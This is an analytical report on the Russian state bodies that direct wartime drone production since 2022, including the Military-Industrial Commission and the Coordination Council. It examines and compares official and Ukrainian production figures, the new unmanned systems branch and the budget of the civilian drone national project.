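# Russia's Military-Industrial Commission and wartime drone production since 2022

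## The Military-Industrial Commission and the Coordination Council

The Military-Industrial Commission, chaired by the president, is the Russian state body that sets arms policy and oversees the defence industry. After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the state set out to produce drones in very large numbers. The Commission and the Coordination Council are the two bodies at the top of that effort. President Vladimir Putin created the Council in October 2022, under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, to coordinate the supply of what the armed forces need for the war. On paper, the two bodies' powers overlap.

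### Drones and arms buying before the invasion

Several kinds of drone are used in the war. Reconnaissance drones such as the Russian Orlan-10 find targets and guide artillery fire. Combat drones such as the Orion are larger and carry weapons. Loitering munitions, such as the Russian Lancet and the Iranian Shahed-136, destroy themselves in the attack. The cheaper kinds are small commercial drones, like those of the Chinese company DJI, and FPV ("first-person view") drones, which an operator flies using the view from the drone's camera.

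Russia buys weapons and military equipment under a long-term plan, the State Armament Programme, and a yearly set of government contracts, the state defence order. The new programme covers 2027 to 2036. According to Life.ru's *Путин на Военно-промышленной комиссии предложил обсудить госпрограмму вооружения* (2026), it and a companion plan for the defence industry are to set the directions for developing and mass-producing weapons. The state defence order has never worked much like a market. "The Defense Ministry twisted arms, issued orders and set its prices," the former deputy finance minister Sergei Aleksashenko says in The Moscow Times' *Amid Ukraine War, Putin is Changing How Russia is Governed* (autumn 2022).

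Drones had been a priority in this system since the war with Georgia in August 2008, which showed how poorly Russian forces could scout for their artillery. According to Pavel Luzin's *Russian Military Drones* (2023), a report for the American think tank FPRI, Russia then bought two Israeli reconnaissance models with a licence to build them, and a handful of private and state firms developed their own. By 2022 the industry had supplied more than 2,000 reconnaissance drones, possibly close to 3,000. Very few of the military's drones could strike targets. The Orion went into quantity production and the Lancet became operational only that year.

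The industry also relied heavily on foreign suppliers. As of 2016–2017, imported components made up as much as 80 percent of a Russian military drone. The Orion used an Austrian piston engine that weighed 74.7 kg. The Russian substitute weighed 96 kg, still contained fifty foreign parts and remained in development when Luzin wrote. Spending was modest too. From 2018 to 2022, state institutions and companies of every kind spent a little over 13 billion rubles buying drones, of which the Defence Ministry and the law enforcement agencies accounted for only 3.9 billion. By comparison, the Orion's maker invested 12.5 billion rubles in a single factory.

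The army's drone shortage was worst below brigade level. The army had built its drone units at brigade and division level, and smaller units went into Ukraine without small drones of their own. They came to depend on DJI models that volunteers, businessmen and regional administrations bought for them. Russia turned to Iranian loitering munitions for long-range strikes in the autumn of 2022. The state therefore needed to expand its existing supply and also to obtain cheap drones in large numbers, often from makers outside the established defence enterprises.

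### The Commission

Putin established the Commission by decree in March 2006. Agentura.ru's *Military-Industrial Commission under the Russian Government* describes it as a permanent body that supervises the distribution and fulfilment of the state defence order and coordinates between the Defence Ministry, the armed forces and industry. Its Soviet forerunner coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons systems.

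The Commission was originally a government body, but in 2014 Putin moved it under the presidency and became its chairman. The Moscow Times' *Putin Tightens Grip on Russian Defense Industry* attributed the change to corruption, inefficiency and incompetence in the industry, which had made it hard for the Commission to get contractors to deliver on time and on budget. Putin said the new status and "broad powers" should help the Commission coordinate the Defence Ministry with other departments and with the defence plants.

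Since then the Commission has had two layers. The Commission proper meets under the president, while its board (*kollegiya*) is a standing body under the government that handles current business (РИА Новости, *Путин изменил состав коллегии Военно-промышленной комиссии России*, 2026). The board coordinates the federal ministries and agencies on defence-industry policy, military science, export controls on military and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, the economy's readiness for mobilisation and drawing up the state defence order. That last task matters most for drones, because whatever the president wants built must be included in the yearly order before a factory receives money for it.

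Putin has changed the Commission's membership several times during the war. On 26 December 2022 he created the post of first deputy chair and gave it to Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and deputy head of the Security Council, according to TASS's *Medvedev becomes Putin's first deputy in Military-Industrial Commission*. The first deputy chair may call meetings and set up councils and working groups inside the Commission, according to Meduza's *Putin creates new position for Medvedev* (2022). The news reports mention no power to sign contracts or move money.

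In June 2024, after a government reshuffle, the new defence minister Andrei Belousov, the industry and trade minister Anton Alikhanov and the presidential aide Alexey Dyumin joined both the Commission and its board. Xinhua's *Putin revamps government body supervising Russia's defense industry* (2024) reports that the decree also updated the job titles of First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov, the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin and Sergei Shoigu, who had moved from the Defence Ministry to the Security Council. Later job changes may have altered that list. In July 2026 Putin added four people to the board only, none of them from a drone maker: a deputy director of the foreign intelligence service, a deputy interior minister and the chief designers of the space corporation Roskosmos and the rocket institute TsNIImash.

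Little of the Commission's work is public. The Kremlin usually releases the president's opening remarks but keeps the discussion that follows closed. On 18 September 2026, for example, the Commission met to review drafts of the new State Armament Programme and the defence industry programme. Афанасьев (2026), in *Путин провел заседание Военно-промышленной комиссии. Главное*, lists the priorities Putin named: the nuclear forces, air defence, drones, precision weapons and digital technology. Such remarks are decent evidence of what the president wants, but they reveal little about how many drones the programme will pay for or who objected.

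### The Council

Putin created the Council in response to a supply crisis. Russian soldiers had complained for months about shortages of weapons, ammunition, medicine and rations, and the mobilisation of September 2022 exposed the Defence Ministry's failures. On 19 October Putin told the Security Council that he wanted a special body under the prime minister. His written instructions, summarised in TASS's *Putin orders creation of special council for military operation needs*, covered the supply and repair of arms and equipment, materials, medical services and logistics. He signed the decree establishing the Council on 21 October.

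Mishustin had two deputies, both deputy prime ministers. According to TASS, he divided the work between them at the first meeting, on 24 October. Dmitry Grigorenko, the government's chief of staff, took regulation and finance. Manturov, who was then also industry and trade minister, took deliveries of all weapons and military hardware, and therefore drones, along with communications devices, clothing and personal equipment.

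Putin chaired a session the next day and gave his reason for creating the new body. He said there would be no results "if we follow standard bureaucratic procedures and hide behind formalities," as translated in The National Interest's *Putin Creates Council to Accelerate Weapons Deliveries to Ukraine*.

The powers in the decree were large. bne IntelliNews' *Putin puts Russia into economic martial law, makes cabinet war HQs* (2022), which relies on the Russian daily Vedomosti's reading of the text, gives the fullest account. The Council could:

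- set supply targets and deadlines, and distribute the budget for meeting them
- deal with the prices of goods and services that the war required
- choose suppliers and contractors, and oversee their deliveries
- issue decisions binding on federal, regional and municipal authorities and on "other bodies and organisations", a phrase that may take in private companies.

Members had to attend in person and could not send a substitute. They included six of the ten deputy prime ministers, the finance and economy ministers, the defence minister and the heads of the main security services. According to the same article, Mishustin reported to Putin every day, but TASS says it was every week. Weekly is more likely, since it appears in the Kremlin's published instructions and Mishustin repeated it himself.

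Sergei Sobyanin, the mayor of Moscow, had a separate and weaker role. Putin asked him to coordinate security measures among the regions and to link them with the federal authorities. He did this through a working group of the State Council, an advisory body that includes the governors, and the group could only make recommendations. He sat on Mishustin's Council by invitation. In *Through pandemic to war*, the political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya points out that this was a step down for Sobyanin from 2020, when Putin set up nearly the same arrangement for Covid-19. Mishustin then led the federal centre, with Sobyanin as his first deputy and coordinator of the regions. Putin reused the pandemic model because he thought it had worked, but he established the new council by his own decree, which gave it a firmer legal basis than the government decree behind the Covid-19 council.

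More importantly for drones, Belousov, who had been Mishustin's deputy in the pandemic centre, got no seat on the Council in 2022. Before he became defence minister in May 2024, he led several state projects on drone production and on financial support for drone makers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*. So one of the officials who knew the drone industry best worked on it from outside the body meant to coordinate supply.

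### What the Council has done since

The Council began to operate regularly through working groups. Their heads reported on their areas in December 2022, according to *Army General Viktor Zolotov participated in the meeting of the Coordination Council* (2022), a notice from Rosgvardia, the national guard, whose commander sits on the Council. By April 2023 the members were checking how agencies had carried out earlier decisions, according to Rosgvardia's *Army General Viktor Zolotov participated in a meeting of the Coordination Council* (2023).

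Mishustin has credited this work with results. In March 2023 he told the lower house of parliament that arms output had risen substantially and that industry was meeting the Defence Ministry's demand (TASS, *Russia substantially ramps up weapons production, PM says*). Late that year, TASS reported, he gave the Council figures for eleven months showing that output of communications equipment, weapons, electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment had grown more than fivefold, while armoured vehicle production had tripled and drone production had doubled. He did not say how many drones were produced, so the absolute increase is unknown. The doubling was also among the smaller increases he listed, which is odd given that the state says it badly wants drones. The figures do not separate the Council's contribution from the effects of larger budgets or the Defence Ministry's own orders.

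The Council was still meeting on 19 February 2024, when Mishustin asked its members to upgrade existing combat systems faster, in remarks reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). It is unclear whether it still met at the end of 2026. Grigorenko left the government in the October 2026 reshuffle (Кузьмин, *Кабинет министров провел первое заседание в обновленном составе*, 2026). Irina Okladnikova replaced him as chief of staff (Герейханова, *Путин подписал указы о новых назначениях в правительстве*, 2026), but that does not establish that she also took his seat on the Council. Lenta.ru's *Объявлены итоги перестановок в правительстве России* (2026) sets out the new division of duties among the deputy prime ministers without mentioning the Council, though a press summary could easily omit it. Manturov kept his post, and the national project for civilian drones went to another deputy prime minister,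 Andrei Nikitin.

### Who does what: an illustrative case

Suppose that the army wants twice as many FPV drones next year. The case is invented, but the offices in it are real.

The requirement starts in the Defence Ministry, which is the customer for weapons the armed forces use. According to Коммерсантъ's *Путин вернул в Минобороны должности заместителей министра по тылу и вооружению* (2026), one deputy minister, Alexander Sanchik, is responsible for ordering weapons and equipment, and another, Alexei Krivoruchko, for developing new models. Krivoruchko once headed and co-owned the Kalashnikov group, which bought the maker of the Lancet. If a request is big enough, it reaches the Commission, where the president can instruct all the members to meet it. TASS's *Putin calls for meeting Russian army's demand for drones* reported that he did so in September 2024, when he told them to meet the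 forces' demand for drones in full.

The money for extra drones comes from the federal budget, which is Finance Minister Anton Siluanov's responsibility. The Commission's board coordinates the preparation of the state defence order, which must include the drones. If they are needed sooner than the yearly cycle allows, the 2022 decree lets the Council set a target and distribute funds.

The Defence Ministry then places the contract. The Council can also intervene at this stage by naming a supplier or dealing with the price. The Industry and Trade Ministry focuses on whether producers have the machines and parts to fill the order, and does not buy the drones itself.

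If the drones arrive four months late, four or five people could plausibly take the blame, and each could point to another. The manufacturer answers to the Defence Ministry under the contract, and Sanchik answers to his minister. Under the 2022 arrangement, Manturov also answers to Mishustin for deliveries, and Mishustin reports to Putin. Responsibility is clear only at the top, because all these lines lead to Putin, who also chairs the Commission that oversees the whole industry.

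The Defence Ministry has also been reorganising. In August 2026 Putin put all the army's logistics services under one deputy minister, Valery Solodchuk. In November he restored the posts of chief of armaments and chief of logistics with the rank of deputy minister, which the ministry last had in 2010. On 2 December the ministry created another council, to bring the work of civilian firms and research organisations into defence, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны создало совет по военно-гражданскому технологическому сотрудничеству* (2026). Its remit resembles Mishustin's 2022 promise to involve business in military production.

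### War cabinet or coordinating layer

Observers disagreed about the Council from its first week. Farida Rustamova and Maxim Tovkailo argued in The Moscow Times in 2022 that it marked a change in how Putin governs and would partly supersede the government. They said it had taken military logistics away from the Defence Ministry and reduced Shoigu, then the defence minister, to one member among many. Some state media compared the Council with Stalin's State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war economy from 1941 and issued decisions binding on every state body. Lawyers whom Vedomosti consulted called the Council's legal nature "supra-governmental".

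Stanovaya doubted that the legal powers would matter much. She questioned whether Mishustin was politically strong enough to make the *siloviki*, the heads of the military and security services, do anything they did not want to do. She pointed to the pandemic, when neither the federal centre nor Sobyanin's group decided much and most of the initiative came from the consumer health agency and the governors. She expected the military to bypass the new bodies and press the regions directly. Aleksashenko was also sceptical, reasoning that if the Defence Ministry had always dictated terms to its suppliers, a council with that power was less new than it looked.

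Later evidence fits Stanovaya's view better, at least on the military side. The notices of Council meetings describe reports and follow-up checks, the work of a coordinating body. Logistics did not permanently leave the Defence Ministry either, and by November 2026 its chief there held the rank of deputy minister. Belousov's appointment probably also weakened the case for an outside supervisor, since it put a civilian with experience of drone projects in charge of the ministry.

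The first reading still has some merit. Mishustin has authority over civilian ministries, governors and budgets, and much of the new drone supply had to come from firms that the Defence Ministry had never dealt with. If the Council could reach those firms and find them money, it might have mattered a good deal without overruling any generals. Showing that it did would require records of its decisions, with prices, suppliers and dates, and the public accounts of its meetings do not include these details.

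## Orders and figures for military drone production, 2022 to 2026

Putin gave many of his orders on drone production in public, and he and his ministers have cited figures for the results. Planned figures count the drones the state intends to make or buy, produced figures count those that factories finish, and delivered figures count those the armed forces receive, which can include imports and stock from an earlier year. Some figures cover every type of drone and others only FPV drones, and officials switch between the two.

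### The first orders

Before he gave the production orders, Putin told the Defence Ministry's board on 21 December 2022 that sections, platoons, companies and battalions should all have drones, linked in a single reconnaissance network, TASS reported. The army's small units had gone to war without drones of their own, so this implied far more drones.

Putin issued the instructions on production at the end of the month. The defence publisher Janes counts 28, covering serial production of drones and their components, infrastructure, training and measures to stimulate demand for Russian models. Putin also ordered a government commission on drones under Belousov, then first deputy prime minister, according to Espreso's *Putin orders to train specialists on drones* (2022). Belousov had no seat on the Council, which had begun work two months earlier.

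In June 2023 Putin called for centres in eleven cities and regions to support the design, testing and production of drones. He also called for higher output of two loitering munitions, the Lancet and the Zala KYB. In December he asked for a range of drones, from heavy strike models to very small ones, and wanted high-tech businesses to help make them, TASS reported.

Press accounts of these orders include no quantities, and ministers at first described growth only in multiples. On 19 December 2023 Shoigu said that drone output had risen 16.8 times, according to Interfax's *Shoigu*. At about the same time Mishustin said that it had doubled. Neither gave a starting point, and they could both be right if they measured from different ones. Shoigu also said that year that supplies of Orlan reconnaissance drones had grown 53-fold since the invasion, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Tours St.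 Petersburg Drone Manufacturing Plant*.

### St Petersburg, September 2024

The Commission devoted its meeting of 19 September 2024 to military drones. Putin visited the Orlan's manufacturer, the Special Technology Center in St Petersburg, the same day. He told the Commission's members to meet the army's demand in full and to keep improving the drones based on combat experience, including with artificial intelligence. According to TASS, he said that some change appeared "almost every week". The Kyiv Independent reported that he also asked for ways to destroy drones by electronic warfare and conventional means, and for specialised research and production centres to design, test and build new models.

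At this meeting he said that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones of various types in 2023 and that the plan was to raise production "almost ten times" in 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin announces plans to increase Russian drone production in 2024* (2024). This suggests a target of roughly 1.4 million drones, but the figure is only an approximation because the 140,000 refers to deliveries and the planned increase refers to production.

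Dividing the 140,000 by the 16.8-fold increase Shoigu claimed gives a rough starting level of 8,300 drones a year. This estimate holds only if both men were counting the same drones over the same period, and nothing they said establishes that.

### The Kremlin, April 2025

The next of these meetings, on 23 April 2025, had a wider agenda that covered the development of the armed forces, the performance of the defence industry and progress on earlier orders to supply what troops needed most. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025) contains the fullest official figures for 2024. Putin said the forces had received over 1.5 million drones of various types and industry had supplied about 4,000 FPV drones to the front every day.

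At 4,000 a day, the supply of FPV drones comes to 1.46 million a year. If that rate held throughout 2024, FPV drones made up nearly all of the total, leaving roughly 40,000 drones of other types. That remainder is too uncertain to use, because a daily rate of 3,900 would nearly double it and a rate of 4,100 would almost eliminate it.

The rate may not have held all year, either. On 30 July 2024 Belousov said that Russia was producing nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, and Janes described production as accelerating. If the average was 2,000 a day in the first half of the year and 4,000 in the second, FPV drones would account for about 1.1 million, and some 400,000 other drones would have reached the forces. Most of those would probably still have been small and cheap.

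The total of 1.5 million drones is almost no guide to the number of larger ones. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, puts Russia's 2024 order for Shahed-type drones at about 12,000, according to the Odessa Journal. That is less than 1 percent of the total. Russia could have doubled its supply of these long-range weapons, or lost half of it, without visibly changing the total.

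Putin said that nearly all defence enterprises had fulfilled their 2024 contracts in full and on time, then admitted that drones were "still in short supply". If both statements are true, the shortage arose mainly because the state had ordered too few drones or because troops were using them up faster than planners expected, not because factories delivered late.

His new orders mostly concerned other things. He wanted faster production of unmanned boats, lasers that can hit drones, satellites for reconnaissance and secure communications, and more AI in command systems. He also told officials to adapt weapons without bureaucratic delays and to rewrite the combat manuals for every level from squad to army.

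### Perm and the missing total for 2025

On 19 September 2025 the Commission met at the Motovilikha Plants, an artillery manufacturer in Perm. In the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), Putin listed two subjects: appointing chief designers for weapons and for priority technologies, and drafting the new State Armament Programme and the defence-industry programme, with the resources for each. He asked for clearer long-term plans for civilian and dual-use goods at defence plants, and acknowledged that those plants were working at maximum load. His published remarks included no figure for drones.

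Officials do not appear to have published a 2025 total comparable with the 1.5 million for 2024. Belousov came closest on 17 December, in a speech to the Defence Ministry's board that Böhme's *Russlands militärpolitisches Fazit 2025* (2026) reproduces in Russian and German. He said that deliveries of the main types of weapons, equipment and ammunition had grown by a third since 2024, but this figure is not specific to drones. He also said that Ukraine had held the advantage in tactical drones in 2024, but that the balance had shifted in August 2025 and Russia now had twice as many as Ukraine.

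### The 2026 figures and the 22-fold claim

The official figures for 2026 are partial too. In June Belousov said that the forces would receive about 20,000 drones able to carry 10 to 40 kg of supplies to the front that year, РИА Новости reported. This planned figure covers only one class of cargo drone. In July Deputy Defence Minister Krivoruchko said that drone deliveries had more than doubled from 2025, according to Казаков (2026), in *Минобороны РФ в 2026 году более чем вдвое нарастило поставки БПЛА*. The article applies this to the first six months of 2026, but Krivoruchko gave no number for either year.

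On 18 September 2026, Putin said that output of munitions, including precision missiles and shells, had grown 22-fold since the start of the war. He was speaking at an awards ceremony, not at the Commission's meeting later that day. АПН's *Путин сказал о росте выпуска военной продукции более чем в 22 раза* (2026) and РИА Новости's *ОПК за время СВО в 22 раза увеличил выпуск средств поражения* (2026) both limit the figure to munitions, but a Vedomosti headline that day applied it to defence output as a whole. Deliveries of radars had risen nearly fivefold and those of armoured vehicles two and a half times. РИА Новости reported that Putin discussed drones separately, saying that their output had grown several times over and, for some classes, tens of times.

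Putin had already given this figure in December 2025, when he said that output of weapons and ammunition was more than 22 times its 2022 level, according to TASS's *Putin notes multiple growth in production of weapons in demand* (2025). If he was measuring the same thing both times, either munitions output had stopped growing or his staff had reused an old figure.

Other claims from the same summer also make the headline hard to believe. Москва 24's *Объемы поставок вооружения и техники с начала СВО выросли в 5 раз* (2026) reports that total deliveries of weapons and equipment grew fivefold. A similar headline in July had the industry minister, Alikhanov, claiming 20-fold growth across the defence industry, but Life.ru's *Алиханов заявил, что выпуск продукции ОПК вырос в 20 раз* (2026) shows that he meant only some product lines.

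When the Commission reviewed the two draft programmes that evening, Putin called air defence the most important area of the new armament programme, promised "special attention" to unmanned systems and asked for rational and precise decisions in every area, РИА Новости reported. The last request probably means that the military wanted more than the available money could buy. The public accounts of the meeting mention neither a quantity of drones nor a shortage.

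### Outside estimates

Ukraine's estimates of Russian FPV production are far higher than any figure Russia has published. In April 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). This implies about 4 million in 2025, or 11,000 a day. In May the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million, along with 7.8 million warheads, according to Romanenko (2026) in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*.

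These are planned figures, and they come from Russia's enemy. They are consistent with Krivoruchko's doubling, but that is weak confirmation because both governments have reasons to publish large numbers. Moscow wants to look strong, and Kyiv wants its allies to see the danger.

Ukraine's forces were to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Denys Shmyhal*. That puts the 2024 figure at about 1.2 million, fewer than the 1.46 million that Putin's daily rate implies for Russia. Yet Belousov said that Ukraine had the advantage in 2024. Ukrainian units may have received many more drones through other channels, or Russia may have reached 4,000 a day only in the second half of the year.

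Belousov's claim that Russia had a twofold lead in late 2025 is also doubtful. Even by Ukraine's high estimate, Russia made only about a third more FPV drones than Ukraine received that year. He may have been describing the front in December rather than the whole year, but in April 2026 the General Staff said Ukraine still led in the use of strike drones.

Estimates disagree even more for long-range drones, which include the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, and the Gerbera, a cheap model that often serves as a decoy. RBC-Ukraine cites a New York Times estimate of Russian capacity from September 2025. Anokhin (2026) counts launches in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Ukrinform reports Syrskyi's estimate of output in *Syrskyi*. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*, by Litnarovych, reports the plan that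 Ukrainian intelligence attributed to Russia in May 2026. The table converts these figures and Skibitskyi's figure for the 2026 defence order to daily rates.

| Source | What the figure counts | Drones a day |
|---|---|---|
| RBC-Ukraine | Capacity for Shahed-type attack drones, September 2025 | about 82 |
| Anokhin | Launches of Shahed-type drones, including decoys, December 2025 | about 166 |
| Odessa Journal | Defence order for Shahed types, including the Gerbera, 2026 | more than 274 |
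| Litnarovych | Planned output of all long-range drones, 2026 | about 301 |
| Ukrinform | Output of all long-range drones, January 2026 | more than 400 |

Decoys account for part of the difference between the figures. Of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025, Anokhin classes 3,065 as strike drones, or about 99 a day, close to the New York Times estimate. Only about 60,000 of the 110,000 drones in the May plan are strike drones.

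Syrskyi's figure is harder to accept. Output of 400 a day in January would already exceed the average rate that Ukrainian intelligence later gave as the plan for the whole year. It would also mean Russia was making more than twice as many long-range drones as it launched. Russia may have been building a stockpile, and Syrskyi may have included types that Anokhin leaves out. Launches are still the safer guide, because over any long period Russia cannot launch more drones than it has made or bought.

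### Foreign parts

How long Russia can sustain these rates depends partly on components. According to Герейханова, Putin told the Security Council in July 2026 that Russia was one of the few countries that could make all the materials and components it needs for serial weapons production. He added that this work raised many questions for almost every agency at the meeting.

The available evidence does not support such a broad claim. Luzin's figure for imported components is about a decade old, so it cannot settle the question for 2026. But Skibitskyi says that Russia has found effective ways around sanctions, which suggests that it does not make everything domestically. None of these sources gives the share of foreign components in a current Russian FPV drone, the most important figure for mass production.

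### The people's defence industry

In Perm, Putin thanked the "people's defence industry", the official name for the small firms and high-tech companies that make military goods outside the established defence enterprises. They deal with the Defence Ministry through a technical council that the ministry runs with the All-Russia People's Front, a pro-Kremlin political movement. By December 2024 they had supplied more than 65 types of product, including 31 types of drone, according to TASS's *Civilian industrial complex supplies Russian army with over 65 types of units*.

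Their share of the volume is harder to establish. TASS's *Civilian manufacturers ramp up drone production to 40,000 units per month* reports the ministry's claim that civilian manufacturers had reached that rate by the end of 2024. That is about 1,300 drones a day, a third of the 4,000 that Putin cited. But the ministry had bought only a little over 100,000 units in total from small design bureaus and civilian manufacturers, equal to two and a half months of production at the claimed rate, and those units were not necessarily all drones.

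So either the makers had only just reached 40,000 a month, or much of their output went to the troops through other channels, such as volunteers and regional administrations. Based on the ministry's purchase figures, the small firms added more to the variety of Russian drones than to the 1.5 million total.

### A separate branch for unmanned systems

The state has also been bringing its drone units under one authority. On 16 December 2024 Belousov proposed a separate branch of the armed forces, the unmanned systems troops, and promised to complete it in the third quarter of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia plans to create new branch of unmanned systems*. Putin established the branch by order in the autumn of 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*.

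The deadline for completing it moved to November 2025 and then to 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia reveals war costs hit 80% of defense budget in rare admission* (2025) quotes an unnamed source who blamed the delays on "the divergent demands of interested stakeholders". According to Syrskyi, the new forces had 80,000 personnel in January 2026, with plans for 165,500 that year and almost 210,000 by 2030.

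The Estonian service expects around 190 battalions, most of them drone units within the Ground Forces, the Airborne Forces and the Naval Infantry. It thinks the branch is meant to centralise command and oversight, absorb the many improvised units formed during the war and give them standard tactics. Most drone crews would therefore still serve with the troops they support, but under common rules.

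### Does centralisation slow innovation?

The Institute for the Study of War has warned that centralising drone units may degrade Russian drone operations by slowing their adaptation. An improvised unit that finds its drones jammed can ask a small workshop directly for a different radio, while a unit in a standard structure may have to wait for someone to approve a new model, write a contract and change the training course. Putin himself has stressed the need for speed, saying that drones change almost weekly and that the side that reacts faster wins.

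A counterargument is that workshops and volunteers cannot pay for millions of drones. Lieutenant Colonel Haydn Gaukroger, who leads the British Defence Ministry's unmanned systems programme for Ukraine, told Janes that Russia can speed up production by concentrating on one system, without constraints from intellectual property and commercial secrecy. Ukraine's experience also suggests that money often limits production. In September 2024, Ukraine could make more than 3 million drones a year but needed foreign partners to finance them, according to the Kyiv Independent.

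Belousov said his ministry worked under "severe financial constraints" in 2025 and restricted spending not directly related to the fighting, according to TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry operates under severe financial constraints this year* (2025). A tight budget makes a large order for a single model attractive because each drone costs less, but it also makes that order a more expensive mistake if the enemy learns to jam the model.

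The reply is convincing about who should pay, but much less convincing about who should choose the designs. A state can buy centrally from many competing firms. Ukraine's procurement agency gets most of its FPV drones through direct contracts with manufacturers, and Russia's technical council could play a similar role. Belousov said that the forces had tested more than a thousand new models of weapons and equipment in combat conditions in 2025, including FPV drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. So centralisation had not stopped experiments by then, though the branch was only a few months old. A better measure would be how long a unit waits for an altered drone after requesting the change, but the Defence Ministry's public drone figures are for deliveries instead.

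## The national project on unmanned aviation systems to 2030

Russia also has an officially civilian drone programme, with its own plans, budget and production targets. News reports often confuse three things:

- The strategy for unmanned aviation, which the government approved in June 2023, is a planning document with goals for 2030 and an outlook to 2035.
- The national project "Unmanned Aviation Systems" is the spending programme for carrying out that strategy. The government backed it in December 2023, and it began in January 2024.
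- Military spending on drones is separate and goes through the defence budget, including the state defence order.

The Finance Ministry planned 26 billion rubles for the national project in 2026. That is about one six-hundredth of Russia's military spending in 2025, which *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) puts at about 16 trillion rubles.

### From Putin's call to a national project

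At the end of 2022, Putin told the government to draft a drone development strategy, according to Interfax's *Russian govt approves UAV development strategy for period until 2035* (2023). In February 2023 he called for Russia to make more of its own drones and build the infrastructure for using them widely, Reuters reported. In April the Russian outlet RBC put the cost at 500 billion rubles, though its sources warned that "any figures are now speculative". The Industry and Trade Ministry had a draft ready by the end of that month, according to www1.ru (2023).

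The government's main goal was to create a new branch of the economy for making and using civilian drones within six and a half years, according to Russian Aviation's *Russian government approves strategy for development of unmanned aircraft until 2030* (2023). The Russian market for drones and drone services was worth about 50 billion rubles in 2022, less than 1 percent of the world total. Services made up three quarters of its revenue.

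Belousov said that the national project would be the main mechanism for managing the strategy. Its main targets for 2030, which he announced in January 2024, were 32,500 civilian drones a year and a 70 percent market share for Russian models. The government would spend 700 billion rubles by the end of the decade, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian official* (2024).

### Five lines of work

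The strategy has five lines of work, and the national project has a federal project for each. The descriptions in the table come from Interfax and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. The draft budget figures come from ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект "Беспилотные авиационные системы" направят 103,3 млрд рублей* (2026).

| Line of work | What it covers | Planned for 2027–2029, billion rubles |
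|---|---|---|
| Demand | Subsidies, state orders and leasing incentives for buyers of Russian drones | almost 10.5 |
| Production | Design, standards, testing and serial production of drones and components | 37.5 |
| Infrastructure | Airfields, heliports and drone ports, with safety and certification | 24.5 |
| Training | Engineers, operators and software specialists | 0.27 |
| Research | New technology for autonomy, navigation, communications and materials | 1.4, all in 2027 |

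These amounts add up to about 74 billion rubles of the project's 103.3 billion total. ПРАЙМ does not itemise the other 29 billion. In October 2026, Alikhanov, the industry minister, told a parliamentary committee that 49 billion would go to developing unmanned aviation over the same three years, РИА Новости reported. The production, demand and research lines add up to 49.4 billion, so he was probably describing his own ministry's share.

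Production is built around a network of research and production centres. On 28 January 2025, at a meeting in Togliatti on drone development, Putin said that 15 centres existed and that Russia planned to have 48 within ten years, according to Rozouvan's *Russia steps up long-term domestic UAV production says Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service*. CSIS also gives the figure of 48, but as part of a project that ends in 2030, five years before Putin's deadline. Some centres specialise, with Tomsk making electrical components and onboard systems and Perm developing engines, according to Military Times. The aviation agency Rosaviatsia expects 35 regions to have infrastructure for unmanned aviation by 2030, according to РИА Новости's *Инфраструктура для беспилотной авиации появится в 35 регионах к 2030 году* (2026).

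The training target is the hardest to reconcile with the project's budget. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia plans to train one million specialists by 2030. CSIS describes the million as expected demand, mostly for operators, technicians and applied specialists. *Власти РФ намерены вложить 4,5 млрд руб. в обучение 22,5 тыс. специалистов* (Калинина, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the authorities were planning to spend 4.5 billion rubles on training 22,500 people over three years, or 200,000 rubles each. At that price, training a million specialists would cost 200 billion rubles, nearly twice the whole project's budget for 2027–2029. The government can reach the target only if it counts much cheaper instruction, such as school lessons and short courses.

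### The money

Spending 700 billion rubles from 2024 to 2030 would average 100 billion a year. Estonian intelligence gave a similar average in early 2025, about 1 billion euros a year. The federal government has budgeted far less.

The Russian Finance Ministry's public guide to the draft budget, *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025), lists 26.0 billion rubles for the project in 2026, 28.6 billion in 2027 and 33.3 billion in 2028. The government's draft budget a year later set 28.0 billion for 2027, 32.0 billion for 2028 and 43.3 billion for 2029. This cut planned funding by about 2 percent for 2027 and 4 percent for 2028. Even the largest yearly sum, for 2029, is less than half the yearly average needed to reach Belousov's total.

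Heavy spending in the early years would not close the gap. Military Times reports that Russia allocated 243 billion rubles to drone making from 2022 to 2025, including two years before the project began. Adding the roughly 129 billion planned for 2026–2029 gives 372 billion, which would leave almost 330 billion of the 700 billion to spend in 2030 alone. Either the 700 billion included a lot of money from outside the federal budget, such as private investment, or the government has given up on that figure without saying so.

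The project's funding may also have been cut earlier. In 2025 Military Times put the next three-year allocation at 112 billion rubles, but the plan for 2026–2028 comes to 88 billion, which would be a cut of about a fifth if both figures cover the same spending. According to www1.ru's *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025), Finance Minister Siluanov announced budget amendments in November 2025 that included 2.6 billion rubles for the project, to support technological independence in drones.

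Pressure on the budget grew in 2026, after oil and gas revenue halved. Новая-Европа (2026) reported that officials were discussing cuts to the national projects in March, while the Finance Ministry promised to spare defence. It mentions road building as a possible target, but not drones.

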